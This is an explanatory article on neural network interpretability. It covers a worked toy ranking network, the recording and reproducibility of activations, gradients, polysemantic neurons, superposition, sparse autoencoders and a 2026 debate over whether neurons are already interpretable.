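# Can engineers trace the numbers inside neural networks, and how much control do people keep over learned systems?

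## What are the numbers inside a neural network, and what does tracing them mean?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, connected units. Unlike an ordinary program, it gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from written instructions. Neural networks recognise faces, rank search results and social media posts, score loan applications and run chatbots. Terms such as "neural" come from the brain, which the design loosely imitates, but everything inside a network is arithmetic.

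The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. Aalto University's course text *Basics of neural networks* describes how it works. A neuron takes numbers from the input or from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight that sets how strongly that connection counts, and adds up the results. It then adds a bias, another adjustable number that shifts the point at which the neuron starts to respond, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that work on the same inputs, and each neuron's result goes to every neuron in the next layer. Engineers call the layers between input and output "hidden", although anyone who runs the network can read their values.

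A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, also called parameters, stay the same from one input to the next once training has ended. The activations are the values the neurons output, and they are computed again for each input.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text, mainly by predicting what comes next. Nearly all are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list, and a block of ordinary neurons then processes each list. These models have billions of weights, but their operations are ordinary, and a network with six weights can show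 most of what is puzzling about them.

### A ranking network small enough to work by hand

Take a search engine that scores pages from two input variables: m, the number of words on the page that match the query, and c, the number of clicks the page has had. Suppose training has produced three neurons, two hidden and one for the output, with every bias at zero:

h1 = max(0, m − 2c)

h2 = max(0, −m + 4c)

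score = 2·h1 + 3·h2

The six weights are 1, −2, −1, 4, 2 and 3. Real training would produce values such as −1.9837, but whole numbers keep the sums easy. Here is the full calculation for two pages.

| | m | c | h1 | h2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 3 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | −3 + 4 = 1 | 2·1 + 3·1 = 5 |
| Page B | 1 | 2 | 1 − 4 = −3, so 0 | −1 + 8 = 7 | 2·0 + 3·7 = 21 |

Page B wins easily. If a person had written the rule instead and chosen score = 3m + c, Page A would get 10 and Page B would get 5, reversing the order. That person could explain the 3, for example by saying that a matching word is better evidence of relevance than a click because catchy titles attract clicks. The reason may be bad, but it applies to one particular number, so a colleague who disagrees knows which number to dispute.

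Nobody can give that sort of answer for the −2 in h1. Training starts from random weights, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, works out which direction to move each weight to shrink the error, and moves every weight a little that way. If human raters think Page A deserves a 6, the tiny network's score of 5 is one point too low. A small increase in the weight from m to h2 raises Page A's score nine times as fast as an equal increase in the weight from h2 to the output, so training moves it nine times as far. With squared error and a step size of 0.001, the −1 becomes −0.982, the 4 becomes 4.006, and the other four weights shift as well. Page A's score rises to about 5.26. Page B's score also rises, to about 21.1, although no rater had expressed a view on Page B. The next example moves the weights again. After millions of such steps, each weight depends on the whole training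 history, and nobody chose its value at any point.

People make many of the choices that shape a network's weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) compares each weight to a knob that a numerical optimiser turns, after the engineer has picked the network's architecture, the data and the measure of error. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly says that people design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students follow those lines without much trouble. The millions of weights that training produces are far harder to understand.

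There is now an exception to "nobody chose the weights". On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT described "weight-space programming", in which a large language model reads and writes a network's weights directly, working from a description in ordinary language and without an optimiser. These weights look quite different from trained ones. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) rebuilt 21 of the group's networks for language tasks and found that 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and that 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The paper concludes that these networks are programs in network form. They resemble a hand-written rule in that each non-zero number has a specific purpose. The networks that rank, score and chat get their weights from training.

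### Recording, explaining and changing

"Tracing" the numbers in a neural network may mean recording their values, explaining the computation, or changing the network's behaviour as intended. These are separate abilities, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one in an argument about another.

The table above records a computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a complete trace of one computation the "straightforward explanation", and note that every neural network has one for every input. The trace amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. They think it is usually a poor explanation, though, because it is neither short nor illuminating. They tie understanding to compression, so on their account a good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers and lets people predict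 new ones.

By that standard the table does badly. Suppose the owner of Page A adds one more matching word. What happens to the score? The obvious guess is that it rises, since m feeds h1 with a positive weight and h1 feeds the score with a positive weight. In fact it drops from 5 to 4. Nothing in Page A's recorded values gives this away, but some algebra on the weights does:

- Where m is at most 2c, only h2 is active, and the score is 12c − 3m.
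- Where m lies between 2c and 4c, both are active, and the score is 8c − m.
- Where m is at least 4c, only h1 is active, and the score is 2m − 4c.

A matching word therefore raises the score only on pages with at least four matches for every click, and lowers it on all others. A page with one click and no matching words scores 12, the same as a page with one click and eight matches. This is an explanation in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. It covers every possible page in three lines and reveals a fault that was not visible in the two worked examples.

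The algebra used only the weights, so a record of the weights contained all the information the explanation needed, but reducing it to three lines was separate work. That work was feasible because two neurons can be on or off in only four combinations. Given enough inputs, 300 neurons can be on or off in 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits, which is far too many to list what the network does in each. Any usable explanation has to rely on some regularity that makes most of the list unnecessary.

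Researchers disagree about whether such regularities exist in large networks. Lillicrap and Kording doubt it. They note that three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact set for Go, and networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, do not readily shrink below about 100,000 parameters. They suspect that the networks are complicated because the world is. What people know about balloons, for example, is a large collection of specific facts, and a system that knows about balloons has to store them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture instead that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, a view they name the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

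In an ordinary neural network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most seem to do several unrelated jobs (researchers call such neurons polysemantic). So OpenAI trained small language models with the great majority of weights forced to zero, and looked for the parts responsible for simple tasks. One task was to close a string of Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A handful of components stored the type of the opening mark, found it again at the end of the string and copied it. These components still did the task when the rest of the model was removed, and deleting their few connections made the model fail at it. The experiment explains how the model does this task, but the models are far smaller than leading ones, and large parts of them remain unexplained.

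Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, shows that a language model can have a complete record of a small network's weights and still often explain the network wrongly. Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as plain text, to three decimal places, with no tools and no means of running the network. The model's arithmetic was good, and it correctly inferred from stored statistics that one network had stopped training after about three updates. It was much worse at working out what the networks were for. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on the animal photographs in CIFAR-10, a well-known public dataset of animals and vehicles. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of an actual CIFAR-10 network, the model still found that they fell into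 two groups, but it misidentified every class pair it interpreted, apparently because it was relying on the dataset's usual order. These were mostly single runs of one model, and engineers, unlike the model, can feed a network inputs and watch what it does.

Changing a network's behaviour as intended takes more than explaining it. Suppose an engineer wants matching words to count in a page's favour, and doubles the weight from h1 to the score, from 2 to 4. Page A goes up to 7. Page B stays at 21, because h1 is zero there, and an extra matching word on Page B still lowers its score by three points. The explanation above suggests a better edit, which is to cut the link from m to h2 by setting the −1 to zero. A matching word then never lowers any score. But on pages with many matches, each click now adds 8 points instead of taking away 4, which the engineer did not intend. Page B still outranks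 Page A, by 24 to 14. The engineer knew all six weights before making either edit. Language models that edit weights directly face this problem on a much larger scale, and *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for the skill, reports that they cannot yet patch faults precisely enough to avoid serious collateral damage.

Engineers can also change a network without being able to explain it. An engineer who has no idea what h1 and h2 do can collect new examples, train the network again and test the result. In 2016, one startup founder predicted in The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* that Google's search engineers would work this way, through "intuition, trial, and error." This often works, but it doesn't show how the network will behave on cases that the tests did not include.

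### Two claims about learned systems

It is commonly claimed that the "black box" of popular writing is a myth because engineers can follow how the numbers behave. Thomas Fel, who studied large vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, prefers the term "glass box". "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he said in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. The claim looks strong if it means only that engineers can record the numbers, but whether they can also explain them depends on how likely one thinks it is that researchers will work out what the numbers mean.

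The other claim is that people lose control when learned systems replace written rules. Matthias made a classic case for it in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that the programmer of a conventional program can explain how it works and can find and fix any error in it. A neural network has no list of facts or rules to inspect, only a matrix of weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its trainer has to infer what it has learned by trying test cases on it. In his account, the programmer gradually changes from a coder into a "creator of software organisms", and control passes to the machine and its environment. Matthias concluded that the makers of such machines cannot justly be blamed for what the machines do, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

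Matthias's argument overstates how well people understand hand-written software, which in large quantities can confuse even the people who wrote it. The more serious problem is that he infers a loss of control from a failure to explain, and the example of the tiny network suggests that the two are less closely connected. He grants that the designer of a neural network still decides its architecture and what its inputs and outputs mean. His most persuasive cases are also machines that keep learning in service, like the lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have tested the weights that caused the trouble, because they did not exist when the lift left the factory. If a network's weights stay fixed after training, its maker can run as many tests as it likes on the exact network it is about to release, and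 can decide not to release it.

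## Can engineers record every number and repeat the calculation?

Anyone with a network's weights can record every number in it, since running the network means computing those numbers. For closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only the company's staff and people the company gives access can do this. Everyone else sends text and gets text back. With open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for download, outsiders can record as much as the makers can.

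Recording these numbers takes a few lines of code. Most researchers use PyTorch, a software library that represents a network as a set of modules, such as one attention block or one layer of neurons. An engineer attaches a "hook" to a module. The hook is a small function that PyTorch runs each time the module finishes, and it saves a copy of the module's output. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a tool that replaces hooks with one block of code, in which a researcher can read the inputs and outputs of every module. It also describes a service that runs such code on large open-weight models for researchers whose machines are too small. A few values are harder to record. For example, fast attention code works in small blocks to calculate how much each token draws on every other token, and it discards the results immediately. An engineer who wants those values has to run slower code or compute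 them again.

### How large the record is

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest open-weight models. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3*, the description that comes with them. A person reading one weight a second would need about 88,700 years to read them all. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI released them on 5 November 2026, and they take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

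Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Nearly every layer contains 896 small sub-networks called experts, and a routing step picks 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion weights are active per token. Each active weight requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the same count: an expert with three weight matrices of size h × d takes 6hd operations per token. Kimi K3 therefore performs roughly 208 billion operations per token, or 208 trillion for an answer of 1,000 tokens. These totals exclude the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, whose number grows with the length of the text.

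There are far fewer activations than weights. Kimi K3 carries each token through 93 layers as a list of 7,168 numbers, so saving the list once per layer gives about 670,000 numbers. In 92 of those layers, the token also passes through 16 chosen experts with 3,072 neurons each, which adds about 4.5 million neuron outputs. At two bytes per number, this is about 10 megabytes per token, or 10 gigabytes for a 1,000-token answer. A laptop can store that, but a person reading one number a second would need 60 days to read the numbers for a single token.

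### Why the same prompt can give different numbers

Suppose a user complains about an answer a chatbot gave a month ago, and nobody recorded anything at the time. Engineers can run the same prompt again with recording switched on, but the second run may not produce the same answer, let alone the same activations.

A chatbot's output can vary between runs partly by design, because chatbots normally pick each token at random, in proportion to probabilities that the network computes. Engineers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the chatbot always picks the most probable token, or they can make the random choices repeatable by storing and reusing the random number generator's seed. Differences caused by rounding are harder to deal with.

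Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, and anything less than halfway there rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap.

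Yuan and colleagues attributed the varying order to the parallel threads of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quoted their explanation and showed that it was incomplete. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns the same bits every time. Results vary because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU code splits up each sum differently depending on how many requests the batch contains. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this in *CoRun* with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, one processor adds a + b + c + d from left to right. One person's numbers therefore depend on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (2025) points out that in models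 built from experts, other people's requests can even affect which experts a token uses.

To measure this effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The two continuations must have been almost tied for rounding to decide between them. A perfect recording of one of the eight runs would show the near-tie, but it wouldn't fully explain why the model produced "New York City", because that depended partly on the other requests on the server.

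A small difference of this kind tends to spread because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal server load. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they rarely agreed for long again.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this with "batch-invariant" GPU code, which always adds in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical, but the code was slower. A test of 1,000 short answers from a smaller model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 after some improvement. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a repeatable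 mode in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Estimates of how much repeatability slows a model have varied widely since then. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the whole batch went through slower code and the rate fell to 415. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant code raised the time for one step of a large model from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. They cut it to 32.6 by filling every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, so that ordinary fast code splits nearly all the sums the same way each time. DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead" for the batch-invariant code it wrote for DeepSeek-V4. One of its methods uses two attention programs, one for full loads and one for the leftovers, that add in exactly the same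 order. The large slowdowns are probably due more to general-purpose code than to repeatability itself, although few operators could match DeepSeek's effort.

Other things besides batch size also vary. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another popular serving program. One test, which is close to the problem of the month-old complaint, compares the numbers a model computes while writing an answer with those it computes when the finished answer is fed back in. An engineer who had kept only the text would try to recover the activations by feeding it back in this way. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four repeatable set-ups matched bit for bit in all 384 comparisons, but the fourth matched in only three of them. For Gemma 3 4B, all four set-ups produced mismatches in this test and in every other. Qin and colleagues then built a serving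 program with a machine-checked proof that such variations cannot change the result. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of SGLang and vLLM.

Most of these mismatches are tiny, and engineers could ignore them for many purposes. They matter more when the hardware changes too. Yuan and colleagues ran one small reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was about 9 percentage points. The variation vanished with 32-bit arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers take twice the memory of 16-bit ones. Batch-invariant code does not remove all the variation, because its results still depend on the GPU's design. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gets identical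 bits on different GPU designs by allowing only one standardised arithmetic operation.

Repeating an old calculation also requires the old weights, which companies often replace. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further and replacing some of its attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. The new version is the same size but scores 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, and a recording of Kimi K3 does not describe it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the French company Mistral gave its trillion-weight Large 4 three weeks of extra training before releasing the weights. Different versions sometimes have nearly the same name. NVIDIA (2026) lists both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which was published in August 2026. Anyone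 can keep a copy of open weights and rerun them indefinitely, while hosted commercial models can change over time, as *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) notes. If the model is closed, engineers can properly investigate the month-old complaint only if the company has kept the version that gave the answer.

### What a gradient adds, and where it misleads

A recording lists the values in a calculation but doesn't show which ones mattered. To find out, engineers usually use the gradient, the rate at which an output changes when one number changes very slightly and everything else stays the same. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient of one output with respect to every weight and activation, so gradients take little compute even in very large models.

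The tiny ranking network shows what they can miss. The table keeps the number of clicks, c, at 1 and varies the number of matching words, m.

| m | Score | Gradient of the score with respect to m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 just below, +2 just above |
| 5 | 6 | +2 |

At m = 3 the gradient is −1, which correctly predicts that the score drops from 5 to 4 when the page gains a word. If the slope stayed the same, the next word would lower the score to 3. Instead the score rises to 6, because the neuron h2 switches off at m = 4 and the slope changes sign. The gradient at m = 3 is correct, but it describes only the slope at that point and doesn't show how close the change is.

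Engineers often divide a score into contributions by multiplying each input variable by its gradient. For Page A, the three matching words contribute 3 × (−1) = −3 and the one click contributes 1 × 8 = 8. These contributions add up to exactly the page's score of 5, but they don't fully explain it. They imply that the page would score 8 with no matching words, but it would actually score 12.

A zero gradient can also be misleading, because a weight that has no effect on one page can affect the score on another. On Page B, h1 is off, so the gradient with respect to the weight from h1 to the score is zero. But on a page with five matching words and two clicks, doubling that weight raises the score from 11 to 13.

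An engineer can test the effect of a larger change by making it and running the network again. This is easy with two input variables, but a prompt of several thousand tokens allows too many changes to try them all. Researchers therefore use gradients to choose which changes to test. The attribution graphs they draw for language models rely on similar local measurements.

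## Does a single number inside the network mean anything?

Gradients can show which of a network's numbers affected an answer, but a person learns little from that unless the numbers stand for something. In the ranking network, m stands for matching words because an engineer chose it as an input variable, but nobody chose what the neuron h1 would stand for. Researchers have argued for years about whether the neurons of large networks stand for anything a person could name, and much of the argument goes back to one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014.

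*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, describes a neuron that was strongly active on pictures of cat faces and the fronts of cars, and that also responded to cat legs. It became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the paper's description of it.

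Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things, so engineers can't explain a network by simply giving each neuron one label and using the labels to interpret recorded values. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a value of 8 may mean the picture contains either one, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which. A strong weight from that neuron to a later one is just as hard to interpret, since it could carry information about animals or about traffic. Switching the neuron off to make the model ignore cars would probably also make it worse at recognizing cats.

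Language models looked even less promising. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) studied a small single-layer model and concluded that the neuron is the natural unit of the computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. A rater scored individual neurons for interpretability on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

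### How three features can share two numbers

Most researchers in the field explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network learns far more features than it has neurons and stores them as overlapping patterns. An example with three features and two neurons is enough to show how this could work.

Treat the two neurons' values as a point on a flat sheet (for simplicity, let them be negative as well as positive). Give each feature a direction from the centre, with 120 degrees between neighbours:

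cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

piano = (−0.5, −0.87)

The pair of numbers stored for a picture is the sum of the directions of the features in it. Reading a feature back means multiplying the stored pair by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the two products. For a picture with only a cat, this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 for the cat and −0.5 for each of the other features.

| In the picture | Stored pair | Readings for cat, car, piano | With negatives cut to zero |
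|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The overlap distorts the readings, an effect researchers call interference. Setting negative readings to zero, as ReLU does, removes much of it. When a picture contains only a cat, the cat's reading is exactly right. When it contains a cat and a car, both readings are half as strong as they should be. When three features are present, they cancel out, and the readings are the same as for an empty picture.

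So the scheme works only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, then 99% of the pictures that contain any of them contain exactly one. Two features also typically interfere far less in a large network than they do here, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

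Neither neuron in the example has a sensible label. The first is at 1 for a cat and at −0.5 for a car or a piano, while the second is at 0 for a cat and takes opposite values for a car and a piano. The mixture is also arbitrary, because rotating all three directions by the same angle leaves every reading unchanged but changes the mix each neuron responds to. Superposition was discouraging because, if networks store features this way, the features that share a neuron may have nothing in common.

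Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. For example, two neurons could represent just two features, with cat at (0.71, 0.71) and car at (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would respond to both features, but each feature could still be read exactly because the two directions are at right angles.

### Training a second network to undo the overlap

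Anyone who knew the three directions could undo the overlap. Nobody knows the directions in a real network, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, an independent developer's release, takes 4,096 values from one layer of a language model. An encoder turns them into 16,384 numbers and sets the negative ones to zero. Each remaining positive number is the strength of one feature. A decoder has a list of 4,096 values for each feature. It multiplies each list by the feature's strength and adds the results, which should give back the original values.

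In the standard recipe, training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity small:

squared error of the copy + λ × (sum of all feature strengths)

The researcher picks λ, which sets how strongly training favours copies made from few, weak features. This penalty is what pushes the dictionary towards the original directions. Take the stored pair for a car, (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains only left, right, up and down can copy it exactly with 0.5 of left and 0.87 of up, for a total strength of 1.37. A dictionary that contains the car direction needs a strength of only 1. (The directions have to keep a fixed length, or training could shrink every strength and stretch the directions to compensate.)

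This objective does not refer to meaning. Researchers look for each feature's meaning afterwards, in the texts that activate it most. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the American interpretability startup Goodfire, reports that the directions often correspond to concepts people understand. It also describes collecting 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, so size alone does not rule the method out.

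The features may still miss much of what the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, considered what happens when an autoencoder's copy replaces the original values in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This suggests that what the autoencoder missed mattered a lot for prediction, though the result was for a single layer and autoencoders have changed since.

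Many features also turned out to be vaguer than their labels. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God". It could be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God, and different teams' dictionaries for the same model did not match. Some of what a model represents may not suit a dictionary of directions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* argues that where the structure in the activations is curved, each straight direction captures only part of it.

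### The V-shape reading

Nick Cammarata, who helped make the cat and car neuron famous, has since changed his mind about it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, he argues that researchers misread their main evidence for superposition. He thinks they can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape, which the pointed face of a cat shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, labelled 4e:55, while round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell leave it inactive. He told MIT Technology Review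 that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

The pool table is better evidence than the cats and cars because nobody using the old label would have expected it. The cat legs in the 2020 description fit a V less obviously.

The essay also retracts the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this as a way to store the car so that later neurons could read it back, as in the three-feature example. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Without the reading step, the dog neurons aren't storing a car in any useful sense. This was the only such circuit in the 2020 paper, and he knows of no other published since.

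His own explanation for most polysemantic neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job during training and then adds related ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the mixture arbitrary. He also found a neuron that responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded, and the Bengali text translated into "pr" words.

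The two explanations lead to different expectations about small networks. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that this did not happen. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

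He blames the messy last layer of the original InceptionV1 on its architecture. In a version with later design improvements but the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. An older experiment, described in *Anthropic's SoLU*, makes this harder to assess. Using a different non-linear function made more of a language model's neurons readable, but it may also have hidden other features and made them even harder to find. The paper counted the result as moderate evidence for superposition. A network full of readable neurons could, in principle, still store things that no single neuron shows.

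### Why 1.7% and 90% do not measure the same thing

Much of the excitement about the essay came from comparing two figures. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In 2026, his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job.

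In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Researchers then tested how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activations across pieces of text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations.

That test is demanding, and a neuron with one clear job can fail it. Suppose a neuron has the values 9, 3 and 1 on three words about ships and 0 on three other words. The label "ships" is correct, but it doesn't explain why the ship words get different values. The best prediction from the label alone is the average, 4.33, for every ship word. That captures 45% of the variance, so the neuron would count as uninterpretable.

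More recently, Hindustan Times reports, Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and a random sample of 500 neurons. He estimates that about 70% of them have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The network's weights haven't changed, so the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and an easier test. The two percentages don't show how much each contributed.

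The 90% figure comes from a different model and counts neuron poles. A neuron with ReLU never has a negative activation, but most recent language models compute a neuron's activation from two sums. The first sum, the gate, passes through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and the neuron multiplies the result by the second sum, which can be positive or negative. If the gate is 3 after that function, a second sum of 2 gives an activation of 6, and a second sum of −2 gives −6. Large positive and large negative activations can have quite different roles. Each of these two ends is a neuron pole, and the audit judged them separately.

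Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron that responds to ships at one pole and recipes at the other counts as two poles with a single meaning each, although the neuron has two meanings. If 90% of poles have a single meaning, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81% of neurons have a single meaning at each pole.

Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% were "not yet understood". Cammarata says these shares depend on what counts as a single thing and on how far one looks into weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. He considered giving no number, but early readers felt lost without one.

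The essay reports "similar results" for Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-weight model, and leaves the details to a companion paper. Goodfire published that paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. Its main results come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion weights, so the published evidence is much stronger for models of that size than for Kimi K3. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders also can't tell whether the methods work on companies' closed models, but thinks it reasonable to expect some of the work to transfer.

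### When does a neuron have only one job?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Several of its examples still looked to him as if they had more than one meaning.

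Cammarata had partly anticipated this. He grants that the percentages depend on the definition, and thinks it matters little for interpretability whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. He cares more about why they share a neuron. If they share it because they are related, understanding one use gives a researcher a good clue to the others, which an arbitrary grouping would not.

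Head Topics reports that on 30 October he revised the essay to make clear that 4e:55 does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This narrows the disagreement about the neuron, because both sides can accept that it responds to cats and cars, and the V shape explains why. An engineer who wants to change the model still faces the old difficulty that switching the neuron off affects both.

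Anyone can make a label fit by making it vaguer, so the best answer to Nanda's complaint is to test whether labels predict anything. Tigges and colleagues did this with descriptions that AI agents had written after experimenting on each neuron. They gave a description to another model and asked it to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text. The model was right 95% of the time, but it would be less reliable in practice than that figure suggests. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of every thousand, and the model wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it raises about 50 false alarms for each real case.

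In a harder test, the model guessed the neuron's activations token by token, in passages where the neuron was strongly active. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the language model worse, and then substituted the guessed values. These repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The researchers could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to explain if the descriptions only summarise texts that someone had already seen.

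These tests deal mainly with strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this focus by showing that the model depends much less on weak ones. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's experts, its prediction error (the "loss") rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. But Bushnaq warned in a comment on autoencoders that small changes in loss can hide a large drop in quality, so the 2.9% rise may understate the damage. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have either one role or one role that matters far more than the rest, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

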